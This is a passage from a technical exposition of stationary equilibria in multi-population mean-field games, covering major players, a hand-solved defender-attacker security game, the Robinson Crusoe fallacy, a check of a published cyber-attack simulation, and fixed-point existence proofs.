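The best-reply condition compares policies only with the distributions held fixed, because it concerns one agent who switches policy alone. Ghosh and Aggarwal point out that although the value function does not contain π_k, the equilibrium policy π_j still depends on π_k, because π_k helps to produce the z_k to which π_j is a best reply.

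### One large player

Suppose a single platform handles all deliveries in town and charges couriers either a normal or a high commission. Let x_0 be its state and π_0 its policy. There is no large group of platforms over which randomness could average out, so couriers cannot replace π_0 by a distribution that they know in advance. A courier's equation becomes

V(x,x_0,z) = max_a { r(x,a,x_0,z) + γ Σ_{x_0'} p_0(x_0'|x_0,z) Σ_y P(y|x,a,x_0,z) V(y,x_0',z') },

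where p_0(x_0'|x_0,z) = Σ_b π_0(b|x_0,z) P_0(x_0'|x_0,b,z). The platform's policy is back, inside the probabilities of its next state. The courier cannot influence these probabilities, but has to know them.

The distribution z will usually not stay constant either. If couriers service fewer vans when the commission is high, the share of good vans rises and falls with the platform's state. In *Learning Discrete-Time Major-Minor Mean Field Games* (2023), the small players' policies therefore depend on their own state, the large player's state and the current distribution. The large player's state acts like a shock that hits everyone at once, but the large player's policy affects the probability of each shock.

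The large player, by contrast, can move z, so its value depends on how the small players respond. *Finite State Mean Field Games with Major and Minor Players* (2016) computes the large player's best reply to a given rule that all the small players follow. *Major-minor mean field games* (2025) likewise looks for a strategy of the large player that takes the distribution of small players into account. In games like these, neither side's policy drops out of the other side's problem.

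Shocks that hit a whole population have a similar effect even without a large player. Laurière and colleagues note that under such shocks, an agent who knows everyone's policy still cannot predict the distribution, so policies should generally depend on the distribution as well as on the agent's own state. *Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty* reaches the same conclusion for agents who are unsure of the transition probabilities and plan for the worst case, where the flow is random even when every policy is fixed. In both cases, an agent needs the others' policies to work out which distributions could come next, as in the master equation.

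### Others who react to an individual

In a game with finitely many players, other players can punish someone who deviates. Doncel and colleagues show that this stops working in the limit of infinitely many players, using a continuous-time prisoner's dilemma. If m_C and m_D are the shares of players cooperating and defecting, a cooperator's cost per unit of time is m_C + 3m_D and a defector's is 2m_D. Defecting always lowers a player's cost by 1, but everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect.

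Suppose each player cooperates as long as everybody does, and defects otherwise. When all cooperate, a player's total discounted cost is 1/β, where β is the discount rate. A player who defects triggers defections that spread through the population, and has a total cost of at least about 2/(β(β+1)) if the population is large. With β = 1/2, the cost is 2 for cooperating and at least about 2.67 for defecting, so cooperation is an equilibrium for any large but finite number of players.

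With infinitely many players, one defector leaves the share of cooperators at exactly 1, so nobody reacts and the defector has zero cost from then on. The only equilibrium is for everyone to defect, which has a cost of 2/β, or 4 in the example.

The punishment rule responds as strongly to one defector in a million players as to half a million defectors. Doncel and colleagues remark that this discontinuity is critical. If the others' behaviour changed continuously with the shares, a single defector in a large population would provoke hardly any response. *An example of multiple mean field limits in ergodic differential games* (2019) studies players who can punish each other and care about long-run average costs. It finds that as the number of players grows, the equilibrium cost can approach any level from the social optimum up to a bound at least as high as the mean-field equilibrium cost.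 This only requires players to observe each other's positions.

Ghosh and Aggarwal allow policies of the form π_k(a|x,z_1,z_2), which can respond to the distributions. For example, shops could threaten to stop advertising if fewer than 80 percent of vans are good. No single courier can trigger this threat, so at a stationary equilibrium only the part of π_k that applies at the actual z_1 and z_2 matters, and it affects the other population only through z_k.

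Suppose instead that shops can recognise individual couriers, and that they refuse to deal with anyone who has a poor rating. The rating is then part of the courier's own state x, and a courier deciding whether to skip a delivery has to know how shops treat people with poor ratings. The distribution of shops over busy and quiet does not contain this information. Neither does a record of what shops actually do, because nobody is refused if every courier keeps a good rating to avoid refusal. We could restore the one-person problem by treating each shop's rule for poor ratings as part of its action and counting the share of shops that use each rule. Otherwise, π_k has to stay in the value function.

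### Rewards that depend on others' actions

In many models, rewards depend on others' actions as well as their states, as when couriers get stuck behind customers on the lake road. Ghosh and Aggarwal note that the value function would then depend on the action distributions v_1 and v_2 and on π_k. Is π_k still needed once we know the population's joint distribution over states and actions?

Let ξ_k(x,a) = z_k(x) π_k(a|x) be the share of population k that is in state x and takes action a. If the others affect the agent only through ξ_1 and ξ_2, the Bellman equation is

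V_j(x) = max_a { r_j(x,a,ξ_1,ξ_2) + γ Σ_y P_j(y|x,a,ξ_1,ξ_2) V_j(y) }.

The value function has the same form as before, with ξ in place of z, and does not need π_k. Knowing ξ_k also gives the policy in every state with z_k(x) > 0, where π_k(a|x) = ξ_k(x,a)/z_k(x). In empty states π_k can be anything, because no players are there to use it.

Whether we can drop π_k depends on which other arguments we list. If we list only z_1 and z_2, we must include π_k, because changing it while z_k stays fixed changes ξ_k and usually V_j. It is redundant again if we list ξ_1 and ξ_2. Later in their paper, Ghosh and Aggarwal extend the model by replacing z_j with the pair (z_j, v_j), without adding π_k. This second version is right if rewards and transitions depend only on these two distributions.

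But the pair (z_j, v_j) can contain less information than ξ_j. Ghosh and Aggarwal define v_j as the share of players who take each action, summed over all states, so it does not show how actions vary by state. Suppose half of the shops are busy, half of the shops pay couriers a high fee, and fees have no effect on whether shops are busy. Couriers earn much more if the busy shops pay the high fee than if the quiet ones do. Both cases have the same z and v but different ξ. Laurière and colleagues stress that the joint distribution is generally not the product of its marginals, because players choose their actions according to their states.

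At the other extreme, the agent may need far less information than ξ contains. Makkar and colleagues study a routing game with 25 origin-destination pairs and 16 routes for each, so ξ has 400 entries. Travel times depend only on the traffic on each of the 56 road segments. Two population policies that put the same traffic on every segment are therefore equivalent for any single driver, even if the policies send drivers along different routes.

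### Continuous time

In continuous time, a discount rate ρ replaces the discount factor, and a reward that arrives t units of time from now is multiplied by e^(−ρt). The actions determine the rates q_j(y|x,a,z_1,z_2) at which an agent moves from x to another state y. Over a short time h, the agent earns about r_j h and moves to y with probability of about q_j h, so

V_j(x) ≈ max_a { r_j h + (1 − ρh) [ V_j(x) + h Σ_{y≠x} q_j(y|x,a,z_1,z_2) (V_j(y) − V_j(x)) ] }.

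Subtracting V_j(x) from both sides, dividing by h and letting h go to zero gives the value equation

ρ V_j(x) = max_a { r_j(x,a,z_1,z_2) + Σ_{y≠x} q_j(y|x,a,z_1,z_2) (V_j(y) − V_j(x)) }.

The consistency condition becomes a balance between the players who enter a state y and those who leave it:

Σ_{x≠y} Σ_a z_j(x) π_j(a|x) q_j(y|x,a,z_1,z_2) = z_j(y) Σ_a π_j(a|y) Σ_{x≠y} q_j(x|y,a,z_1,z_2).

The value equation contains both distributions but not π_k. The policy π_k appears in population k's own balance equation, which is where z_k comes from.

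Most of the continuous-time literature uses a continuous state, such as a position in space, and costs in place of rewards. Laurière and Shi (2026), in *Picard-Based Acceleration of Newton Continuation for Mean Field Game PDE Systems*, write down the discounted stationary equations for one population. With two populations they become

ρ u_j − ν_j Δu_j + H_j(x, m_1, m_2, ∇u_j) = 0,

−ν_j Δm_j − div( m_j D_pH_j(x, m_1, m_2, ∇u_j) ) = 0.

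Here u_j(x) is the lowest expected discounted cost from position x, and m_j is the density of population j, which integrates to 1. The terms with Δ come from random movement, whose strength is ν_j. The function H_j, called the Hamiltonian, is

H_j(x, m_1, m_2, p) = sup_α { −b_j(x,m_1,m_2,α)·p − f_j(x,m_1,m_2,α) },

where b_j is the velocity that results from the control α and f_j is the running cost. The supremum plays the same role as the maximum over a in the Bellman equation. D_pH_j is the derivative of H_j with respect to p, and −D_pH_j is the velocity under the optimal control. The agent's own control is therefore inside both equations, while the other population's control is in neither. The other population enters only as the density m_k. *On the variational formulation of some stationary second order mean field games* (2017) has the same structure for any number of populations, with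 long-run average costs instead of discounted ones.

We can solve a simple case by hand. Suppose couriers move along a street and want to be close to the customers, whose average position is M. A courier at x who moves at speed α pays α²/2 + (c/2)(x − M)² per unit of time. Then H = p²/2 − (c/2)(x − M)², and the value equation has the solution

u(x) = (a/2)(x − M)² + νa/ρ, where a is the positive solution of a² + ρa = c.

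The optimal speed is −a(x − M), towards the customers. With ρ = 0.2 and c = 1.2, for example, a = 1, and a courier two blocks away returns at a speed of two blocks per unit of time. The customers' control does not appear in this solution, but it affects the customers' density, which determines M. If customers moved around more quickly but their average position stayed the same, neither the couriers' costs nor their best policy would change.

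The other population's control also reappears in continuous time if the distribution moves and the agent knows only its current value. *On Discounted Infinite-Time Mean Field Games* (Song and Yang, 2026) treats one player separately from the rest of a single population and derives a master equation for U(x,μ), the player's cost when the population starts from μ. This equation adds a term to the value equation, an average over the population that involves everyone's optimal velocity. The added term is the rate at which U changes because the distribution is moving. If the distribution is stationary, the term is zero and the master equation reduces to the value equation for a constant density.

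## How does the other population's policy still shape the equilibrium policy?

The shops' policy affects couriers only through the share of busy shops it produces. Its effect on the couriers' equilibrium policy was hard to see in that town because a small change in either population's policy would not have changed the other's best policy. In the game below, which we can solve completely by hand, each population's best policy depends on the other's.

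### Defenders and attackers

Each defender runs a computer system that is either secure or exposed. Each attacker is either idle or active. Let x be the share of defenders whose systems are exposed and m the share of attackers who are active. Everyone has discount factor γ = 0.9.

| State this period | Choice | Payoff | State next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| secure defender | none | 0 | secure with probability 2/3, exposed with probability 1/3 |
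| exposed defender | repair | −m − 0.9 | secure |
| exposed defender | wait | −m | exposed |
| active attacker | none | 0.8x | active with probability 2/3, idle with probability 1/3 |
| idle attacker | arm | −0.9 | active |
| idle attacker | wait | 0 | idle |

The two populations affect each other's payoffs but not each other's transition probabilities. *Beyond Nominal Equilibria* (Jeloka, Ganguly and Tsiotras, 2026) makes the same assumption for any number of populations.

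A defender takes m as given and has the Bellman equations

V(secure) = 0.9 × [⅔ V(secure) + ⅓ V(exposed)]

V(exposed) = −m + max{ 0.9 V(exposed), −0.9 + 0.9 V(secure) }.

A defender who never repairs loses m in every period once exposed, so V(exposed) = −m/(1 − 0.9) = −10m. The first equation then gives V(secure) = −7.5m. Being secure next period instead of exposed is worth 2.5m, or 2.25m after discounting, and a repair costs 0.9. Repairing is therefore better than waiting if m is above 0.4 and worse if m is below it. At m = 0.4 the two choices are equally good, and the values are −3 for a secure defender and −4 for an exposed one.

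An attacker takes x as given:

W(active) = 0.8x + 0.9 × [⅔ W(active) + ⅓ W(idle)]

W(idle) = max{ 0.9 W(idle), −0.9 + 0.9 W(active) }.

An attacker who never arms has W(idle) = 0 and W(active) = 0.8x/0.4 = 2x. Arming brings 0.9 × 2x = 1.8x and costs 0.9, so attackers are indifferent at x = 0.5. Their values are then 0 when idle and 1 when active.

### The only equilibrium

Let σ be the probability that an exposed defender repairs, and α the probability that an idle attacker arms. The share of exposed defenders is constant if as many defenders become exposed as get repaired, (1 − x)/3 = xσ. The same reasoning for attackers gives m/3 = (1 − m)α. Solving for the shares,

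x = (1/3)/(1/3 + σ) and m = α/(α + 1/3).

If m were below 0.4 in equilibrium, no defender would repair, and every defender would eventually be exposed (x = 1). An active attacker would then earn so much that every idle attacker would arm, which gives m = 1/(4/3) = 0.75 and contradicts m < 0.4.

Now suppose that m is above 0.4. Every exposed defender repairs, so x = (1/3)/(4/3) = 0.25. Attackers then do better not to arm, so m = 0, which is again a contradiction. If the two populations took turns playing best replies, each waiting for the other's share to settle, they would cycle forever.

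That leaves m = 0.4, which requires α = 2/9. Some idle attackers arm and others wait, so both choices must be best replies, which requires x = 0.5 and hence σ = 1/3. The equilibrium is therefore unique. In each period, a third of the exposed defenders repair and two ninths of the idle attackers arm, while half of all defenders are exposed and 40 percent of all attackers are active. One sixth of all defenders become exposed each period and the same share repair, while two fifteenths of all attackers lapse and the same share arm.

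As with the couriers when demand was weak, an individual defender does equally well with any repair probability, but x stays at 0.5 only if the average repair probability is 1/3.

### A different policy with the same share

Suppose 8/15 of the attackers always arm when they are idle, and the other 7/15 never do. Attackers in the first group are active three quarters of the time and those in the second are always idle, so the share of active attackers is 8/15 × 3/4 = 0.4, as before. Defenders still have values of −3 and −4, and repairing and waiting are still equally good.

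Attackers could also change when they arm. With α = 2/9, an attacker is idle for 4.5 periods on average and active for 3, so the active share is 3/7.5 = 0.4. If every attacker instead tossed a coin after lapsing to decide whether to stay idle for 4 or 5 periods, the long-run active share would still be 0.4, and defenders would again have no reason to respond.

Both changes leave the game in equilibrium, since attackers are indifferent when x = 0.5. Both require more than a single stationary policy for the two states. If all attackers use the same α, then m determines α, because each share m comes from only one α. So in this small game, if we keep m fixed, we can change only who arms or how long they wait, not α.

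### A different policy with a different share

Now suppose that something outside the game fixes α at a value other than 2/9, and let defenders respond.

| Arming probability α | Active share m | Best reply of an exposed defender | V(secure) | V(exposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 1/4 | never repair | −1.88 | −2.50 |
| 2/9 | 2/5 | any mixture | −3.00 | −4.00 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | always repair | −3.23 | −4.31 |

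α does not appear in the defenders' Bellman equations. But halving it changes the best policy from an even choice between repairing and waiting to never repairing, and raising it by half makes repairing the only best choice.

The first and third rows are not equilibria because attackers would change their policy. If no defender repairs, every idle attacker wants to arm, and if every exposed defender repairs, no idle attacker does. In the middle row, any σ is a best reply for the defenders, so the attackers' payoffs determine σ, as we can see by changing them.

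### Making attacks more expensive

If the cost of arming rises from 0.9 to 1.08, the benefit of arming is still 1.8x, where x is the share of defenders who are exposed, so attackers are now indifferent at x = 0.6. For x to reach 0.6, σ has to fall to 2/9. The defenders' equations don't change. Defenders are still indifferent at m = 0.4, so α is still 2/9, and their values are still −3 and −4.

A 20 percent increase in the attackers' cost made the defenders repair less and left the attackers' behaviour unchanged, because each population's indifference condition contains its own costs and the other population's share. The defenders' condition determines m, which the attackers' policy produces. The attackers' condition determines x, which the defenders' policy produces, so a change in the attackers' costs changes the defenders' policy.

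The defenders' average value also falls slightly, from −3.5 to −3.6. The value in each state is unchanged, but more defenders are in the bad state. An active attacker's value rises from 1 to 1.2 because there are more exposed systems to exploit.

If we had treated the attackers' problem as a one-person problem and kept x at 0.5, arming would have brought 0.9 and cost 1.08, and we would have predicted that attacks stop altogether. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, called this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after a man who plans as if he were alone on the island. His main example is a game between drivers who may speed and police who may patrol. When this game has no pure-strategy equilibrium, the equilibrium frequency of speeding depends only on the payoffs of the police, so higher fines reduce patrols and leave speeding unchanged.

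In a mean-field game, a single attacker is in Crusoe's position because their choice has no effect on x. The one-person calculation therefore correctly gives an individual's best reply to the old share. It can't be used to predict what the whole population will do, because x changes when everyone responds.

With an arming cost of c, attackers are indifferent at x = c/1.8. Defenders can produce any x from 0.25 to 1, so the active share of attackers stays at 0.4 for costs between 0.45 and 1.8. Above 1.8, arming isn't worthwhile even if every defender is exposed. The active share then drops to zero, and defenders never repair because nobody attacks them. Below 0.45, every idle attacker arms and every exposed defender repairs. Tsebelis's general theorem covers these cases by stating that a player whose payoffs change either keeps the same mixture or switches to mixing different actions.

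Cheaper repairs have the opposite effect. If a repair costs 0.45 instead of 0.9, defenders are indifferent at m = 0.2. The active share of attackers and the defenders' losses both halve, giving defenders values of −1.5 and −2. Half of the defenders are still exposed, and a third of those still repair in each period, so counting repairs would miss the benefit of subsidizing them.

### How general is this?

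Tsebelis's evidence from real policing was indirect. He cited a 1978 review of deterrence research that found no firm evidence that heavier penalties reduce crime. This is consistent with his model, but also with penalties having a modest effect that is hard to measure. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) used evolutionary dynamics to revisit the puzzle that neither the penalty nor the gain from a crime affects the equilibrium crime rate.

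Weissing and Ostrom (1991) objected that the conclusion holds only in some cases. In our game, it depends on the arming cost not entering the defenders' payoffs. Suppose attackers pay 1.08 for better tools, which raise an exposed defender's loss from m to 1.2m. The defenders are now indifferent at m = 1/3, so the arming probability falls to 1/6. The change in the attackers' cost now comes with a change in their own behaviour, because the better tools also affect the defenders' payoffs.

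Beliefs can have the same effect as costs. Jeloka and colleagues study populations that don't fully trust their forecast of the others. Each population maximizes its reward against the worst flow that the others could produce within a distance ε of the forecast. Their games have a finite horizon, but the idea carries over to our steady state. Suppose defenders, but not attackers, guard against an active share up to 0.1 higher than the actual share m. The worst case for a defender is always the highest share, so defenders are indifferent when m + 0.1 = 0.4. In equilibrium, only 30 percent of the attackers are active, and the defenders repair exactly as often as before.

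| Version of the game | Exposed share x | Repair probability σ | Active share m | Arming probability α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.4 | 2/9 |
| arming costs 1.08 | 0.6 | 2/9 | 0.4 | 2/9 |
| repair costs 0.45 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.2 | 1/12 |
| arming costs 1.08, loss is 1.2m | 0.6 | 2/9 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| cautious defenders | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.3 | 1/7 |

### When the danger comes from one's own population

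The result also changes if there are no attackers and the defenders endanger each other. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Mean Field Games* (2020) has such a model. Computers are healthy or infected, a repair makes an infected one healthy, and the risk of infection grows with the share that are infected.

We can change our game so that an exposed defender loses x per period instead of m. The defender's calculation is the same with x in place of m, so defenders are indifferent at x = 0.4, which requires σ = 1/2. If the repair cost rises from 0.9 to 1.08, they are indifferent at x = 0.48 and σ falls to about 0.36. The defenders' costs now affect their own policy, because that policy determines the share x in their indifference condition.

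Huang and Ma (2019), in *Binary Mean Field Stochastic Games*, prove a general version of this for one population. Each player has a risk level between 0 and 1, which drifts upwards unless the player makes a costly effort that resets it to 0. The cost of a given risk level increases with the population's average risk level z. The best reply is then a threshold policy, where the player makes the effort when their risk level is at or above some level θ. Under the paper's assumptions, a higher effort cost raises both θ and z in equilibrium.

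The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the cost of effort rises but θ does not. Then average risk does not rise either, so an individual's risk costs no more than before, while effort costs more. The player would therefore wait longer before making the effort, so θ would rise.

In the numerical example, the cost of being in state x is x(0.2 + z), effort costs 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9. The threshold is about 0.485 and the average state about 0.346. Raising the effort cost by 0.01 raises the threshold by about 0.012 and the average state by about 0.003. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) gives a related ten-state example without discounting. There, the policy also switches from almost never repairing to almost always repairing, at a severity of about 0.5, and the mean severity is about 0.317.

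Threshold policies are another reason not to expect the result of our two-state game to hold in all games. Our attackers make a decision in only one state, and in equilibrium they are indifferent there. With a continuum of states, players strictly prefer to act in some and to wait in others, and a change in their own costs moves the boundary between these states.

### A simulated cyber-attack game

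Ghosh and Aggarwal simulate their two-population model with 100 defenders and 100 attackers. Each agent has one of eleven states, 0, 0.1, …, 1. A high state means a vulnerable defender or a weak attacker. In each period, an agent can pay to return to state 0. Otherwise, its next state is equally likely to be any level from the current one up to 1.

Let E(z_1) and E(z_2) be the mean states of defenders and attackers. A defender in state x and an attacker in state y receive

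r_1 = −g_1 x − g_2 x max{E(z_1) − E(z_2), 0} − λ_1 (if the defender acts),

r_2 = −g_1 y − g_2 y max{E(z_2) − E(z_1), 0} − λ_2 (if the attacker acts).

The second term in each line links the populations. Being vulnerable hurts defenders more if attackers are, on average, in lower, stronger states than defenders. The parameters are g_1 = 0.2, g_2 = 0.1 and λ_1 = λ_2 = 0.5. The algorithm can choose only policies that act in state x with probability 1/(1 + exp(θ_1 x + θ_2 (1 − x))).

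The learning algorithm produced nearly the same policy for both populations. Agents almost never act in states below 0.3 and always act in states above 0.5. The reported mean states are 3.997 for attackers and 3.955 for defenders, evidently on a scale from 0 to 10. In state 0.3, attackers act slightly more often than defenders, which Ghosh and Aggarwal attribute to the attackers' slightly higher mean. They attribute the gap to the parameter that checks convergence, and the similarity of the policies to the symmetry of the game.

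The run shows that the algorithm can settle on a pair of policies and treats two identical populations alike, but it gives very little evidence of how one population affects the other. When the two means are equal, both linking terms are zero, and each agent faces a one-person problem that does not involve the other population. At the reported means, the linking term raises an attacker's cost of being in state y only from 0.2y to about 0.2004y. The gap between the means is also well within the sampling noise. The algorithm estimates each distribution from 100 agents, and with policies like these, the estimated mean has a standard error of about 0.35 on the same scale, eight times the gap.

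We can check the reported policies, since the one-person problem is simple. Compare two agents who never act, one starting in state 1 and one in state 0. The first stays at 1. The second moves on average half of the remaining distance to 1 in each period, so the expected gap between them is 1, then 1/2, then 1/4, and so on. One reset in the worst state therefore saves

0.9 × 0.2 × (1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + …) = 0.18/0.55 ≈ 0.33

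with γ = 0.9, and it costs 0.5. Ghosh and Aggarwal do not give the discount factor of the simulation, but the saving is less than 0.4 for every γ below 1. A reset from any better state saves even less, so the best policy is never to act. The condition that Huang and Ma derive for continuous states gives the same bound.

This also determines the equilibrium of the game as printed. The population with the lower mean, or both populations if the means are equal, has no linking term, so its members never act and all end up in state 1. The other population's mean is at least as high, so its members are all in state 1 too. The threshold policies in the simulation are not best replies to the reported means. For an agent who starts in state 0, with γ = 0.9, acting from state 0.4 upwards has a total cost of about 2.47, compared with 1.64 for never acting.

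Measuring states from 0 to 10 in the rewards as well would not explain the simulation's result. It would make the penalty for vulnerability ten times as large, and with γ = 0.9 it would then be best to act in every state, even state 0. So either the simulation used parameters other than the printed ones, or the learning algorithm stopped far from a best reply.

In this model, one population's policy can shape the other's only if the populations differ. Suppose g_1 = 0.2 and g_2 = 0.1 as before, γ = 0.9, and a reset costs defenders 0.4. If a reset costs attackers 0.5, they never act, their mean state is 1, and the linking term for defenders is zero. Defenders never act either, because even in the worst state a reset saves them only 0.33, less than the 0.4 it costs.

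If the attackers' cost falls to 0.1 and no other parameter changes, their best policy is to act in every state except 0, which gives them a mean state of about 0.26. If defenders continued never to act, their mean state would be 1, and the linking term would raise the cost of vulnerability from 0.2x to about 0.274x. A reset in state 1 would then save about 0.45, more than its cost of 0.4. In equilibrium, defenders reset only from state 1, with a probability of about 0.35, and have a mean state of about 0.71.

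## When does a stationary equilibrium exist, and when is it the only one?

The game between defenders and attackers has exactly one stationary equilibrium, and checking the cases by hand was enough to find it. This isn't feasible in larger games. Fixed-point theorems can still prove that an equilibrium exists, but not where it is or whether it is the only one.

### Two fixed-point theorems

By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself has a fixed point. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. On the interval from 0 to 1, f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1, so f(z) − z is at least zero at z = 0 and at most zero at z = 1. Since f(z) − z is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere on the interval.

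Kakutani's theorem allows the map to send a point to a set of points, which is necessary when best replies tie. Each of these sets must be nonempty and convex, and the map must have a closed graph, meaning that if z_n converges to z, and points y_n taken from the sets at z_n converge to y, then y belongs to the set at z. On an interval, the graph can then have vertical pieces but no gaps. In the couriers' town with weak demand, the graph stays at 0.8 until the share of good vans reaches 0.6, drops vertically to 0, and stays there. The vertical piece crosses the diagonal at 0.6, the equilibrium share.

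### The proof for finitely many states and actions

*Dynamic Population Games* applies Kakutani's theorem to the policies and the distributions together. It allows any finite number of populations and assumes only that rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the policies and distributions.

A candidate equilibrium is a pair (π, z), where π contains the action probabilities of every population in every state and z contains the population shares. Together they consist of finitely many nonnegative numbers, divided into groups that each sum to 1. The set of candidates is closed and bounded, and it is convex because any weighted average of two candidates is also a candidate.

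Given (π, z), let V_j be the value of following π_j forever while nothing else changes, and let Q_j(x,a) be the Q-values computed from V_j. The map sends (π, z) to a new policy and a new distribution. The new policy can be any that uses only actions with the highest Q-value in each state, and the new distribution is z moved forward one period under π.

A finite set of actions always contains a best one, and any mixture of best actions is also a best choice, so the set of new policies is nonempty and convex. The new distribution is uniquely determined.

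The graph is closed because V_j and Q_j vary continuously with (π, z), which holds because V_j solves a system of linear equations that always has exactly one solution. Suppose a sequence of candidates converges to (π, z), and for each candidate we choose a new policy that uses only best actions, so that the new policies also converge. If an action is strictly worse than another at (π, z), it is also strictly worse for all candidates late enough in the sequence. The new policies for those candidates give it probability zero, so their limit does too.

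Kakutani's theorem now gives a pair (π, z) that belongs to its own image. The distribution z does not change in one period, so it is stationary. The policy π_j uses only actions with the highest Q-value, so

V_j(x) = max_a Q_j(x,a)

in every state. This is the Bellman equation for the best reply. It has only one solution, so V_j is the highest value that any policy can achieve, and π_j is optimal. Checking deviations of a single period was therefore enough, and the proof never has to solve for an optimal policy along the way.

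*Dynamic Population Games* gives a second existence proof, which turns the dynamic game into a static one. For every population and state, one group chooses actions, with the Q-values as payoffs. For every population, another group chooses states, and the payoff of a state is its net inflow of players under the current policies. In a Nash equilibrium of the static game, every occupied state has the highest net inflow. Empty states cannot have a negative net inflow, and all net inflows sum to zero, so every net inflow is zero and the distribution is stationary. Static games of this type always have a Nash equilibrium, so the dynamic game has a stationary equilibrium.

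### Do players have to randomise?

If players could use only pure policies, the set of policies would be finite and therefore not convex, so the proof would fail. The conclusion can fail too, as it did in the town with weak demand.

As with the attackers, individual couriers do not have to randomise. If three quarters of them always service worn vans and the rest never do, the share of good vans is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. But describing a population by the share using each pure policy becomes unwieldy, because the number of pure policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With ten states and two actions in each, there are 1,024 pure policies, whereas a randomised policy needs only ten probabilities.

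In many economic models, firms choose how much to invest from a continuous range, and equilibrium doesn't require mixed policies. Light and Weintraub (2019), in *Mean Field Equilibrium*, prove that an equilibrium in pure policies exists if rewards and transitions are continuous, the set of states is compact and every distribution has exactly one best reply. The states may be finite, countable or continuous. The best reply is unique if, for example, rewards are jointly concave in state and action and strictly concave in the action, rewards and next states rise with the current state, and returns to investment diminish. If best replies are not unique, the pure ones may not form a convex set, and the same problem arises as in the couriers' town.

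### Looking for the distribution or one number instead

Neumann proves existence in continuous time with finitely many states and actions, for rewards that are continuous and transition rates that are Lipschitz continuous in the distribution. The proof eliminates the policy and applies Kakutani's theorem to distributions alone, which requires the distributions produced by best replies to form a convex set. This is not obvious, because averaging two policies does not generally average the distributions they produce. In the couriers' town, the share of good vans is 0 if worn vans are never serviced and 0.8 if they always are, but 2/3 if they are serviced with probability 1/2. The proof therefore uses the joint distribution ξ over states and actions. If the distribution inside the transition rates is held fixed, stationarity is a linear condition on ξ, so the average of two stationary ξ is also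 stationary.

The proof in the January 2019 version has a small mistake, but the theorem is correct. The proof's map selects the stationary ξ with the highest reward per period, without accounting for how long a player takes to reach it. In the town with weak demand, this map would give 72.5 percent good vans, the equilibrium for long-run average rewards, instead of 60 percent. The proof can be fixed by having the map select every stationary ξ that uses only actions that are optimal under discounting. The map's values are still nonempty and convex, and its graph is still closed.

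In the risk game from the previous section, where players make an effort to reset their state once it reaches a threshold θ, Huang and Ma need only Brouwer's theorem to prove that an equilibrium exists. Each average risk level z has one best threshold, which determines a long-run distribution of states with mean Γ(z). A fixed point of Γ is an equilibrium, so it remains to show that Γ is continuous.

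Γ can jump when the threshold reaches 0. If the threshold is 0, all players reset every period and the mean state is 0. If it is slightly higher, a player at 0 waits, moves to a positive state, and then resets. When a waiting player's next state is uniform between the current state and 1, the player alternates between 0 and a state that averages 1/2, so the mean is 1/4. Huang and Ma rule out this jump by assuming that the effort cost exceeds the most a player in state 0 could save next period by resetting now.

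Their numerical example narrowly violates this assumption, because the effort cost is 0.5 and a reset can save at most 0.9 × 1.2 × 1/2 = 0.54. The example still has an equilibrium because the jump is at z ≈ 0.91, far from the fixed point at 0.346.

### When states have no upper limit

These proofs all assume that the states form a closed and bounded set. If a firm can grow without limit, there may be no stationary distribution.

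Suppose a firm of size x earns x per period and can grow by one unit at a cost of 1, with γ = 0.8. An extra unit earns 1 in every later period, which is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4 today. Every firm therefore invests in every period and grows forever, so there is no stationary equilibrium. Limiting sizes to 100 would create one, in which all firms have size 100.

Now suppose that a firm of size x earns √x. Growing from 3 to 4 adds 0.27 per period, which is worth 1.07 today, but growing from 4 to 5 is worth 0.94, so firms that start small stop growing at size 4.

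*Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players* develops this idea into conditions for existence with infinitely many states. The conditions impose a form of decreasing returns to larger states, which keeps each firm's size stable over time and ensures that only a small share of firms is very large. In one of its models, firms invest in quality, and a firm of quality x earns an amount proportional to

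(x + 1)^θ / Σ_y z(y)(y + 1)^θ

minus its investment. Returns to quality decrease if θ is below 1. The paper finds similar conditions for firms that benefit from each other's research and for firms that become more efficient with experience.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The paper argues that models with increasing returns may have no stationary equilibrium, and that a few firms tend to dominate the markets they describe. The mean-field description would not suit such markets anyway, because it treats each firm as negligible.

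### Games without a stationary equilibrium

Without continuity, a stationary equilibrium can fail to exist even with two states. Suppose a good van earns 10 if at most 60 percent of vans are good, and 5 otherwise, for example because the town stops paying a subsidy. Servicing a worn van is worthwhile only if a good van earns at least 7.5. If the share of good vans is at most 60 percent, everyone services and the share becomes 80 percent, but if it is higher, nobody services and the share falls to 0. No share is therefore stationary, and mixing doesn't help because no share makes couriers indifferent. The best-reply graph isn't closed, since driving is a best reply at shares just above 60 percent but not at 60 percent itself. If the subsidy instead fell gradually between 59 and 61 percent, a good van would earn 7.5 at 60 percent, and there would be an equilibrium at that share.

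Existence can also fail because no stationary policy is optimal. This happens if agents care about the risk in their total discounted income. Suppose there is only one state, and every week an agent chooses between a safe income of 4 and a gamble that pays 10 or nothing with equal probability. The agent minimises

E[exp(−0.15 Σ_t γ^t r_t)],

which penalises risk, and γ = 0.8. Discounting makes later gambles smaller from today's point of view, so they matter less for total risk. In the first week, the gamble is worth a certain 3.3 to the agent, and in the third week about 3.8. In the fourth week it is worth 4.06, more than the safe income. The best policy is to play safe for three weeks and gamble from then on. There is nothing wrong with the distribution here, which is trivially constant, but the best-reply condition has no stationary solution.

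With finitely many players, existence can fail in a different way. Fink's theorem requires finitely many states, and Yehuda Levy's "Discounted Stochastic Games With No Stationary Nash Equilibrium" (2013) gives counterexamples with finitely many players and actions but uncountably many states. One of the two original examples contained an error, and Levy and Andrew McLennan replaced it in 2015. Light and Weintraub's theorem, by contrast, covers a continuum of states. In their games, a player responds only to the distribution, not to what each rival would do in each of uncountably many situations.

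### One crossing

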